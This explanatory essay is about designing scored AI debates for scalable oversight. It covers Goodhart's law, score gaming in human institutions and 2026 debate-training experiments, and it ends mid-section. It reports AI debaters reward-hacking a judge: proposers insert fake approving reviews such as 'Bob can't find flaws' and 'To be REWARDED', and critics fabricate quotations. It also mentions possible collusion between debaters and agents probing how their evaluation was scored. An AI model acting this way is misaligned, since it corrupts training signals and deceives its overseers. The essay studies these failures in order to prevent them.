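# Designing scored debates for AI oversight so that the score is hard to game

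## What a scored debate is and how its score can part from the truth

In a scored debate, AI systems argue for and against an answer, and a judge decides who wins. The judge may be a person or another AI model, usually one weaker than the debaters. The verdict produces a score, which developers use either to train the debaters or to decide whether to trust the answer. Researchers study the method as a form of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Debaters earn the score by convincing the judge, so a designer has to ask how often a convincing answer is also true, and whether that changes as the debaters practice.

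### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how a human can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and an AI system can learn these by imitation. For other tasks, such as making a robot with awkward controls do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done well. In a third group, the supervisor cannot reliably recognise a good answer, because it may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point the flaw out, but the supervisor would then have to judge that objection, which may have flaws of its own. In a debate, the two systems keep answering each other until they reach a point the supervisor can judge.

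In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the agents think decides the question, not a full comparison of the two places. If the first agent switches to Hawaii halfway through, it loses, because switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

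If both agents play well, a single line of argument can settle a question too large for the judge to work out alone. Suppose they dispute how many primes lie below some enormous number, and the judge can only add, subtract and test one number at a time for primality. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the critic says which. The agents keep halving the disputed range until one number remains, which the judge tests. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect play, a judge limited to fast computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They offered this as an analogy and did not expect real systems to achieve it.

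"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment. Two debaters looked at a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false label beforehand, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. That is a large gain, but neither debater could lie about a pixel. In a debate in words, most of the evidence is the debaters' own assertions, which can be false.

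The paper's case for debate rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and training should push them towards it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether the premise holds for statements that are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues also worried that a judge may already believe the false answer, or that a sound refutation may need concepts the judge lacks. The premise therefore depends on the judge too, because a refutation that the judge cannot follow does not help the honest agent win.

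### One debate, from answer to score

Many of the experiments that followed gave two debaters opposing answers to defend. In a few studies from 2026, a proposer instead gives its own answer and a critic responds to it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model in both roles on competition mathematics, with a smaller model as judge. One of their debates is about a problem that reduces to finding the smallest possible product of two sums. Three positive numbers multiply to 1, and the two sums, that of the numbers and that of their reciprocals, add up to 8.

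If the first sum is E, the second is 8 − E and the product is E(8 − E), which shrinks as E moves away from 4 in either direction. The minimum therefore depends on how far E can get from 4. The proposer treated the three numbers as the roots of a cubic equation, showed that E has to be at least about 3.62, put that value into the formula and gave a minimum of about 15.86. The algebra is correct, but the proposer mistakenly assumed that E can equal this lower bound.

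The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that when E takes that lowest value, the cubic has only one real root, so no three such numbers exist. The judge checked the claim, agreed, and voted for the critic. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, so the proposer was off by less than one percent. The judge never found that figure. It spent a long time trying other approaches without success, then returned to the one claim it could verify. This is roughly the division of labour that the 2018 proposal was meant to achieve.

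Kenton and colleagues tell the judge to decide only whether the final answer is correct, but they point out that a faulty derivation can still end in the right number. Strictly, then, a judge that finds a mistake should also work out the answer for itself, which is much harder than confirming the mistake.

To turn verdicts into scores, Kenton and colleagues ask the judge eight times and score each debater by the share of votes it wins. If six of the eight votes go to the critic, the critic scores 0.75 and the proposer 0.25. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) define the same payoffs formally in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, where the first player receives the probability that the judge accepts and the second receives one minus that probability. Neither formula includes the correct answer.

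This arrangement also departs from the original. Irving and colleagues stressed that nobody in their game has to lie, because both agents choose what to argue and may agree. A critic whose payoff is one minus the proposer's doesn't have that choice, so when the proposer is right, the critic can win only by making a true answer look false.

### Two kinds of error

A judge can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). Kenton and colleagues give an example of false acceptance from a run without a critic. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, each placed on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top letter next. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first, counted the possible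 sets of untyped letters among 1 to 7, and confidently answered 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive partway through the afternoon, so the correct count is 704. The judge repeated the proposer's reasoning, including the assumption, and accepted the answer.

In another of their debates, the proposer solved a logarithm problem correctly, but the critic wrongly claimed that its handling of a special case contained a contradiction. The judge worked through the claim and dismissed it. If the judge had accepted the claim, the result would have been a false rejection.

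A little arithmetic shows how these errors let a score drift away from the truth. Let p be the share of the proposer's answers that are right, a the rate of false acceptance among wrong answers and b the rate of false rejection among right ones. The proposer's average score is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

For example, if p is 0.7, a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the average score is 0.72. If the proposer then becomes less accurate but more persuasive, so that p falls to 0.6, a rises to 0.6 and b falls to 0.05, the average score rises to 0.81. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the model had improved.

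Reward hacking means raising the score without doing better at the task. It is usually called judge hacking when it exploits the judge's mistakes. The proposer can do this by causing false acceptances, and the critic by causing false rejections. Kenton and colleagues look for judge hacking by tracking how well verdicts match the truth during training. They measure this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and accounts for both kinds of error, and they treat a fall in the coefficient as a sign of hacking.

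The two errors may not do equal damage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that a false acceptance reinforces flawed reasoning, while a false rejection only withholds a reward the model had earned. That seems right when only the proposer is trained, but it is less convincing when the critic is trained too, because each false rejection then rewards the critic for a bad argument.

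### What debate is up against

Debate is an alternative to simpler ways of producing a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the score comes from an automatic check against the correct answer, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs tasks with checkable answers, and even on those tasks a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning or tamper with the tests meant to check its code. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the score. Training on debates before an AI judge is a kind of RLAIF in which the model also faces an opponent.

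Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and no opponent replies. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, with the consultant equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Beating this version is not much of an achievement, because it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Elasky and colleagues instead use open consultancy, where the consultant defends its own answer. Readers who see a claim that debate beats consultancy should check which version the experimenters used.

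### Three uses of a score

The same debate score can be used as a training reward, a one-off verdict or a grade for the quality of an argument, and gaming threatens some of these uses more than others.

When the score is used as a training reward, it changes the debaters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton use the critic and the judge to make that reward accurate, but keep only the proposer's opening answer when they put the trained model to use, as they explain in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (a longer paper has the same title). Irving and colleagues also planned for the agent to be able to answer without a debate after training.

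When a debate is used for a one-off verdict, two systems debate an answer, the judge rules, and the user either relies on the answer or throws it away. Nobody updates the model, so the debaters have no chance to learn what this particular judge falls for. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that systems that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

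A grade for argument measures who argued better, which is separate from whose answer is right. The 2018 proposal leaned toward this kind of grading. Its sample instruction gives the win to the agent that said "the most useful true thing", and it suggests that judges might award any score between −1 and 1 instead of a plain win or loss. The finer scale is meant to reduce the strong incentive that a losing debater has, under win-or-loss rules, to gamble on a misleading claim. However, inflated grades for argument are harder to catch than wrong answers, because an experimenter can look up whether 15.86 is the right minimum but has no answer key for who argued better.

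Gaming is worst in training, where it accumulates. A phrase that happens to win an undeserved vote in a one-off debate affects only that debate, but in training it becomes slightly more common at the next step, wins again before the same judge, and becomes more common still. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process counteracts this. They report that an AI judge was hackable in every set-up where they trained a single model against it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that such tricks spread readily because a weakness in the judge may be exploitable on nearly every question, whereas mathematical skill has to suit the question at hand. On tasks with no answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

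### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he wrote of British monetary policy that a stable statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) opens with the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

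Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways a score can diverge from the goal it stands for. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M. In a debate, G is whether the answer is right and M is the share of votes. The harder the regulator selects on M, the more the difference between the two matters.

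In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for luck. If a developer samples a hundred solutions and keeps the one with the most votes, its score is probably somewhat too high, because some of the votes were flukes. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest kind, since in their simple model higher scorers are still better on average. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because one can discount high scores in advance. Asking the judge eight times, as Kenton and colleagues do, also reduces the noise, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes all eight times.

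The severity of the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that normally distributed errors do little harm. But if large errors are common enough and the errors have a thicker tail than the goal itself, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a *lower* true value. Their model does not apply exactly to debate, because a share of votes cannot exceed one, but it still gives designers a reason to check the answers with the very highest scores.

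The extremal kind appears when selection reaches cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A judge that was reliable on ordinary one-page solutions may be useless on the dense, oddly formatted ones that a long training run produces. Demski and Garrabrant note that this is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the relation can change suddenly.

The causal kind occurs when a designer acts on a feature that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, a designer might notice that critiques quoting a specific line tend to be correct, and so require every critique to quote one. Critics who object to a sound proof will then quote a line of it too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as another example: if informative answers happen to be long, a reward that favours length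 will produce longer answers that are no more informative.

In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own aims breaks the relation. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras for the reward. The equivalent in a debate is a critic that invents a quotation from the proposer's solution because the judge does not check it against the text. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not extend to stronger models. Four years later, Kenton and colleagues observed critics fabricating quotations in debates with a weakened judge.

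## How scores were gamed in debate contests, exams, hospitals and AI leaderboards

Debating leagues, schools and hospitals have struggled with gamed scores for decades, so they have a record of what happened after the rules changed. Research on AI debate is too new to have much of a record. Competitive debate is the closest in form to AI debate, but there is almost no data on whether the better case wins. By far the best data comes from ambulance targets in England, which look nothing like a debate.

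### Competitive debate

In American policy debate, two teams of two students argue over a proposal, and a judge picks the winner. Each speech has a time limit. America Magazine explains that, by convention, a team concedes any argument it does not answer, however inane.

The convention that unanswered arguments count as conceded rewards whoever can say the most. Debaters call the technique "spreading", from "speed" and "reading". A former high-school debater told the USC Digital Folklore Archives that speakers read prepared evidence aloud at 300 to 400 words a minute and share the documents so others can follow along. Ordinary conversation runs at roughly 150 words a minute. In a six-minute speech, a debater speaking at conversational pace says 900 words, while one speaking at 350 words a minute says 2,100. If an argument takes 100 words to make and 100 to answer, the slower team can answer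 nine of its opponents' 21 arguments and concedes the other twelve.

Spreading also affects which arguments debaters choose. America Magazine gives the example of a claim that a new retirement programme will trigger a nuclear war. The claim takes a few seconds to make, but the other side still has to spend time answering it.

Debaters also adapt to the judge. Some judges reward a team for speaking fast to put its opponents at a disadvantage, and others penalize it. Many American judges post a written statement of their preferences, called a paradigm, which teams read before the round. If the judge dislikes speed, a team can improve its chances by slowing down, even though its arguments are no better.

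Anyone in the room can hear spreading, so detecting it takes no statistical test. Organisers responded by founding new formats. Lincoln-Douglas debate began around 1980 as a slower alternative to policy debate, and Public Forum followed about twenty years later as a stronger reaction against speed. But according to The 3NR's *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020), an article on a website for policy debaters, Lincoln-Douglas is now often as fast as policy debate, and so are many Public Forum rounds. The article argues that under strict time limits, debaters have always spoken as fast as their audiences would tolerate. *An Overview and Comparison of Contemporary Debate Formats*, by Aktar, Üzelgün and colleagues, describes constant format changes as normal in debating communities. But if a new format keeps the time limit and the judge's ballot, debaters still have most of the same reason to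 speed up.

Nobody knows how much spreading harms the verdicts in student debates. The questions have no answer key, so nobody can count how often the faster team won with the worse case. A word limit rules out fast talking in an AI debate, but a debater can still fill its allowance with many short claims.

### Machine-graded essays

Essay-marking software scores features it can count. ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, uses a program called e-rater that includes essay length among its measures. To show how little such programs understand, Les Perelman, a writing specialist formerly at MIT, helped to build the BABEL Generator, which produces grammatical nonsense full of the features they measure. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* quotes one example, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?", and reports that several scoring programs gave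 this kind of writing high marks.

ETS researchers had already tested one of these tricks by swapping longer, rarer words into essays, and scores rose only modestly. But they replaced just 5% of the words, and a student trying to game the program has no reason to stop there. Researchers testing whether a score can resist gaming should try about as hard as a determined cheat would.

ETS then added a filter. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, showed that software could flag BABEL essays without harming a large set of essays written in good faith. They also acknowledged that this dealt with only one gaming strategy and that developers should broaden what the scoring covers. In a sharper commentary, NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, complained that ETS had gone after the people exposing the fault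 instead of improving the marking. It added that expert human readers would catch the nonsense too. Perelman later shuffled pairs of short BABEL essays together to make longer ones, because e-rater still favoured length.

The fault probably did little harm on the GRE, because a person also marks the essays. It matters more where the program marks alone, as an AI judge usually does in training. Filtering out one known trick helps there, but new tricks can still work because the program still rewards length.

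### School tests

When American states and cities began to reward and punish schools for their test results, some teachers stood to gain a lot from higher marks. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* mentions merit pay of up to $25,000 in California, and states where entire school staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of poor results. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* lists ways that some teachers cheated, including changing pupils' answers, telling pupils the right answers and obtaining the exam in advance.

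Both cheating and good teaching raise scores, so Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, looked for two signs together in data from Chicago's public schools: unexpected changes in a class's scores from one year to the next, and suspicious patterns in the answers, such as many pupils in one class giving an identical run of responses. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They singled out "bright line rules", where a small difference in the score has large consequences.

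Chicago then let Jacob and Levitt test their method. In spring 2002, the city retested more than 100 classrooms: some that the algorithm had marked as likely cheats, some with large gains but unsuspicious answer sheets, and some chosen at random. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) reports that scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while the other two groups kept their gains. The comparison with the high-gaining classes shows that the method could tell a cheat from an excellent teacher. Levitt later wrote in *Freakonomics* that the city dismissed about a dozen teachers and that cheating fell by more than 30% the following year.

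Teachers can also raise scores within the rules by drilling the topics and question formats that a particular test tends to use. Checking for doctored answer sheets will not detect this, but a second test can. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied a large school district that had switched from one standardised test to another. Third-graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year in the first year, but recovered within a few years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, which teachers no longer prepared them for, and these pupils did about as badly as pupils had done on the new test in its first year. The recovery therefore came more from familiarity with the test than from better mathematics.

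### Ambulances

From 1996, ambulance services in England had a target of reaching 75% of calls about immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. At first, missing it had few consequences, and in 2000–01 only three services met it. In 2002 the government brought ambulance services into its system of star ratings. A service that missed the target badly received no stars, which disgraced it publicly and put its chief executive's job at risk. By 2004–05, 26 of the 31 services met the target.

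Some of that improvement came from altered records. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes an official inspection which found that about a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The inspectors plotted the number of calls at each response time. In unaltered records, the number declines unevenly as times get longer, with no sudden change at eight minutes. In some services, it spiked at eight minutes and dropped immediately afterwards.

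*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) explains how the inspectors tested these breaks. They fitted a line to the number of calls that took between seven and eight minutes, used it to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine, and compared the prediction with the recorded number. In most of the services they judged to have a significant break, the recorded number fell outside the 95% prediction interval. The inspectors also had to rule out innocent explanations. One service had a spike at every whole minute because its staff had entered many of the times by hand and rounded them.

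The inspectors estimated that even the largest corrections had added at most six percentage points, while reported performance had risen by up to 20. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the improvement was real. Wales had the same target but no star ratings. Its ambulance service kept missing the target, which the Welsh government lowered to 65% and then to 60%.

Bevan and Hamblin find the loose definitions of a life-threatening call more troubling than the altered times. Each service decided for itself what counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues chose the category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, although the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Some services were also alleged to have moved ambulances from the countryside to towns,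 where they could reach more calls in time.

The gaming continued after it was exposed. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, an audit found that six of the 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. The following year, auditors reported that control-room staff in Wiltshire had altered the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls, years after inspectors had named the service as one of the worst offenders.

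The government changed the rules in 2017. NHS England's medical director, Bruce Keogh, recommended the change in a letter, *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017). He explained that the first vehicle to arrive stopped the clock, even if it was a motorbike. This had happened to a quarter of the patients who needed hospital treatment. Services often sent several vehicles to one patient to stop the clock sooner, and one in four ambulances turned back before reaching the scene. Under the new rules, when a patient goes to hospital, only the vehicle that takes them there stops the clock, except in the most urgent category, which has an additional standard for transport.

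The government also replaced the eight-minute cut-off with targets for the average time and for the 90th percentile, the time within which nine calls in ten get a response. Small alterations affect an average much less than they affect the share of calls that meet a cut-off. Suppose a service has 1,000 calls and staff change the recorded times of 50 of them from 8 minutes 20 seconds to exactly 8 minutes. The share of calls within eight minutes rises by five percentage points, but the average falls by only one second.

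NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* (2018) found that services were sending fewer vehicles to each call and that nobody had reported a serious incident caused by the changes. For most callers, however, the wait for an ambulance had barely changed. The two most urgent categories also contained more calls than expected, so classification was still a problem. A better measure also does not increase the number of ambulances, and response times remained long. The average for the second category was meant to be 18 minutes, but by 2025–26 the NHS was working to a temporary target of 30 minutes, which it missed by four seconds, according to HSJ (2026), a health service trade journal.

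### Emergency departments and waiting lists

Hospitals had a similar target, which required patients to leave the emergency department within four hours for a ward, another hospital or home. Bevan and Hood compared the official figures for 2004–05 with patient surveys. Officially, 96% of patients left in time, but only 77% of those surveyed said they had. Some hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were sure they could see them within four hours. One large hospital met a separate target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

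Waiting times also bunched just under the four-hour limit. In 2011–13, more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before it. But *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) estimated how long people would have waited without the target, and found that it had shortened the affected waits by 21 minutes. Doctors admitted more patients, in some cases perhaps only to stop the clock, but fewer patients died.

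*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (Institute for Fiscal Studies, 2020) discusses the same research and puts the benefit at around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Deaths fell most among patients with sepsis, strokes and other conditions where delay is dangerous, and there was no effect for several cancers, as one would expect if shorter waits were the cause. Bunching at a threshold shows that people are responding to it, but other evidence is needed to tell whether they are working faster or manipulating the figures.

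The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Capital Incentive Scheme Analysis* (2025) recommended that awards for four-hour performance also depend on 12-hour waits, to protect patients who need a bed. A scheme in March 2026 set conditions for both and offered hospitals a share of £80 million. In *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance ‘no cause for celebration’* (2026), the college welcomed the slight reductions in waits but still thought the scheme had fallen short. Nationally, 77.1% of patients left A&E within four hours in March 2026, just below the 78% target, and 76% did in May, according to Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times*.

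The NHS did meet its target for planned treatment that March, when 65% of patients on the waiting list had waited less than 18 weeks. Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026) notes that 70% of the year's progress came in the last two months, helped by £120 million of extra funding. The next month, the think tank's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026) reported that the improvement had stopped.

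Experts quoted in HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* attributed most of March's improvement to a record number of patients who came off the waiting list without a reported treatment. NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) gives duplicate entries as one legitimate reason for such removals. In *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*, a Sky News analysis carried by Vibe 107.6, an NHS statistician said these removals were running below their pre-pandemic level. Each removal may well have been proper, but if hospitals make more of these removals just before a deadline, the figure improves without anyone receiving more care.

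### AI leaderboards

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, write a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. A high rank is good publicity, so developers want one. Like the judge in a debate, the voters often cannot check which answer is right.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that the site had let some large developers test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors above the model's true rating, an example of regressional Goodhart's law. The researchers also submitted two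 identical copies of one model, which received different ratings.

Large developers also received more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all votes and prompts, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. In an experiment, training on data from the site more than doubled a model's win rate on similar prompts. The researchers recommended limiting the number of private versions and banning the withdrawal of their scores. The site's operators disputed some of the findings and argued that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public cannot use.

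In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. When the leaderboard's operators tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. They then tightened their rules on what developers may submit.

Voters also tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers. In 2024 the operators introduced "style control", which adds the length of each answer and its use of headings, bold type and lists to the statistical model behind the ratings. The model estimates how many votes these features attract and removes their effect. Some small models with a polished style fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. In 2025 the operators made the adjusted ranking the default. The adjustment corrects only for length and formatting, so a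 flattering or confident tone can still win votes. It may also penalise answers that need to be long.

In the examples so far, people gamed the scores, but in August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents had tried to find out how their evaluation was scored.

### Remedies that recur

Independent audits have the best record against gaming. The retest in Chicago, the old test in Koretz's district and the patient surveys all revealed differences that the official score had hidden. They worked because nobody was preparing for them or had much to gain from influencing them. For ambulances, Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording how often patients' hearts restart after a cardiac arrest. If response times improve and this figure doesn't, someone should ask how the services reduced their times. The equivalent in AI debate is a set of questions that the experimenters know the answers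 to and keep out of training. The set gradually loses its value if developers also use it to choose which model to keep.

Bevan and Hood also recommend unpredictable checks, because a complete description of how the authorities will measure performance almost invites gaming. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are on. In AI training, a random check can reveal a problem to the developer, but it discourages a trick only if failing the check lowers the reward. If a trick gains one point per debate and the developer checks one debate in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 20 points for the trick to lower the average reward.

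Limits on form have worked less well. Time limits encouraged fast talking, and formats meant to be slow became fast again. Style control helped with the features it measures. Such limits are easy to apply and probably worth having, but they don't fix the judge's other weaknesses, which debaters can exploit instead.

Separating the grader from those it grades also helps. Chicago's teachers had access to their pupils' answer sheets, ambulance services recorded their own response times, and AI developers chose which of their scores to publish. Supervisors can also benefit from good scores. Bevan and Hood suspect that central government had little desire to look for gaming because good figures helped it too. An AI company that presents rising debate scores as evidence of progress has a similar reason not to look for gaming, even if its judge is honest.

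Removing sharp thresholds reduces the temptation to game the score, as the arithmetic of the ambulance targets shows. Scoring debaters by their share of several votes has a similar effect, because changing one vote moves the score only a little.

### Where the comparison with AI debate breaks down

A critic in an AI debate earns its score by finding faults, and it checks every answer. Nobody in a hospital earns anything by exposing a colleague's false figures, and the inspectors of ambulance services came occasionally and late. Among the human contests and targets described above, only competitive debate has an opponent who is rewarded for finding faults, and its example is not very reassuring. Opponents in competitive debate answer bad arguments, but their presence also gives each team a reason to make more arguments than the other can answer.

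People also differ from trained models in their motives. Bevan and Hood distinguish people who game the system when they can from "saints", who report their own failures, and "honest triers", who don't volunteer their failures but don't manipulate the data. Some hospitals reported their own errors, and whistle-blowers revealed some of the false ambulance times. A model may start training with honest habits, but if dishonest arguments win more votes, training will tend to weaken those habits.

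The ambulance services also had plenty of room for real improvement, which may be why the real gains were so much larger than the false ones. Late in training, a debater may have little left to gain from better answers, and fooling the judge may then be the easier way to get a higher score.

In other respects AI developers are better placed than hospital inspectors. They can record every debate in full, show the same debate to a different judge and repeat a whole training run with one rule changed, whereas nobody can rerun a medical emergency under different rules.

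## What debaters learned when trained to win an AI judge's vote

In 2026, two teams trained AI models to debate mathematics problems and used answer keys to check whether the winning arguments were right. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues found that adding a critic reduced reward hacking. Wells, Velja and colleagues found that their critics learned to hack the judge, although the proposers' answers still improved. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams used problems of different difficulty, chose different judges and set very different limits on how much the critic could say.

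### Earlier training with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Two copies of a small Llama 3 model debated multiple-choice questions about short stories, with one assigned the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. The researchers sampled pairs of speeches from the same point in a debate and trained the model to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

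As the debaters trained, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters also learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more.

Refutation contributed little to the gain. The judge was right 77% of the time with real debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both answers by consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Debates with one round of speeches worked as well as debates with two. The judge seems to have benefited mostly from seeing evidence for both answers side by side.

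A mathematics problem has no hidden story to quote from, so a critic has to find a fault in the reasoning. Arnesen and colleagues also assigned the sides, so they could measure whether the judge improved but not whether the model's own answers did. The 2026 experiments let the proposer choose its answer and measured how often that answer was right.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to debate before a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged throughout. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. They trained the debater on half of the problems and used the other half to measure its progress. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The debater started slightly below that level but soon surpassed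 it.

The experiments compared three sources of reward for the proposer. In the baseline, an ordinary form of RLAIF, the judge saw only the solution. In a debate, it also read an opponent's critique. RLVR, which relies on the answer key, gave a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve. Both debaters reasoned before writing, and neither the judge nor the other debater saw that reasoning. The proposer scored r, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic scored 1 − r.

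A single model learned both roles, proposer and critic. For each problem, the training program picked either the solution or the critique, generated several versions, and ran the debate to a verdict for each. For example, it could compare several critiques of the same solution and reinforce the ones that won more votes. About half of each batch trained the proposer and half the critic.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

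At its peak, the proposer solved 72.6% of the held-out problems without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% under RLVR. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap between the baseline and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The 45% figure is uncertain because it depends on a single RLVR run. If that run's true peak were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the same debate result would recover about 66% of the gap. Debate's lead over the baseline is better supported because it is based on four debate runs and three baseline runs. The team estimated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

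The gain of two percentage points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. In the baseline, accuracy soon began to fall while the score kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Comparing only the peaks therefore understates the critic's practical benefit, because a developer without an answer key would probably train past the peak.

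The comparison favours debate in one respect, because the team cut the debaters' learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two-player training stable. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model, and a model that changes more slowly takes longer to discover tricks. The team reports no baseline run at the lower rate, so slower training may explain some of the stability. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because a slowed-down baseline should still have started to decline soon after its peak, while accuracy in the debates held steady for the remaining 60% of the run.

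Two debaters who improve at the same pace keep getting the same results against each other, so a steady score can't show whether they are still learning. To check, the team matched proposers from one stage of training with critics from slightly earlier and later stages. Proposers kept improving against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics kept improving against a fixed proposer until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently.

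### What the proposer learned without a critic

In the baseline runs, the proposer learned to include approving passages in its solutions, written as if by the judge or an opponent. The wrong answer of 128 to the problem about the secretary's letters came from one of these runs. After the working, the proposer added an imaginary review in which "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the prompts), predicted an "Easy win" and wrote "To be REWARDED". About 90% of solutions contained such impersonation when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%.

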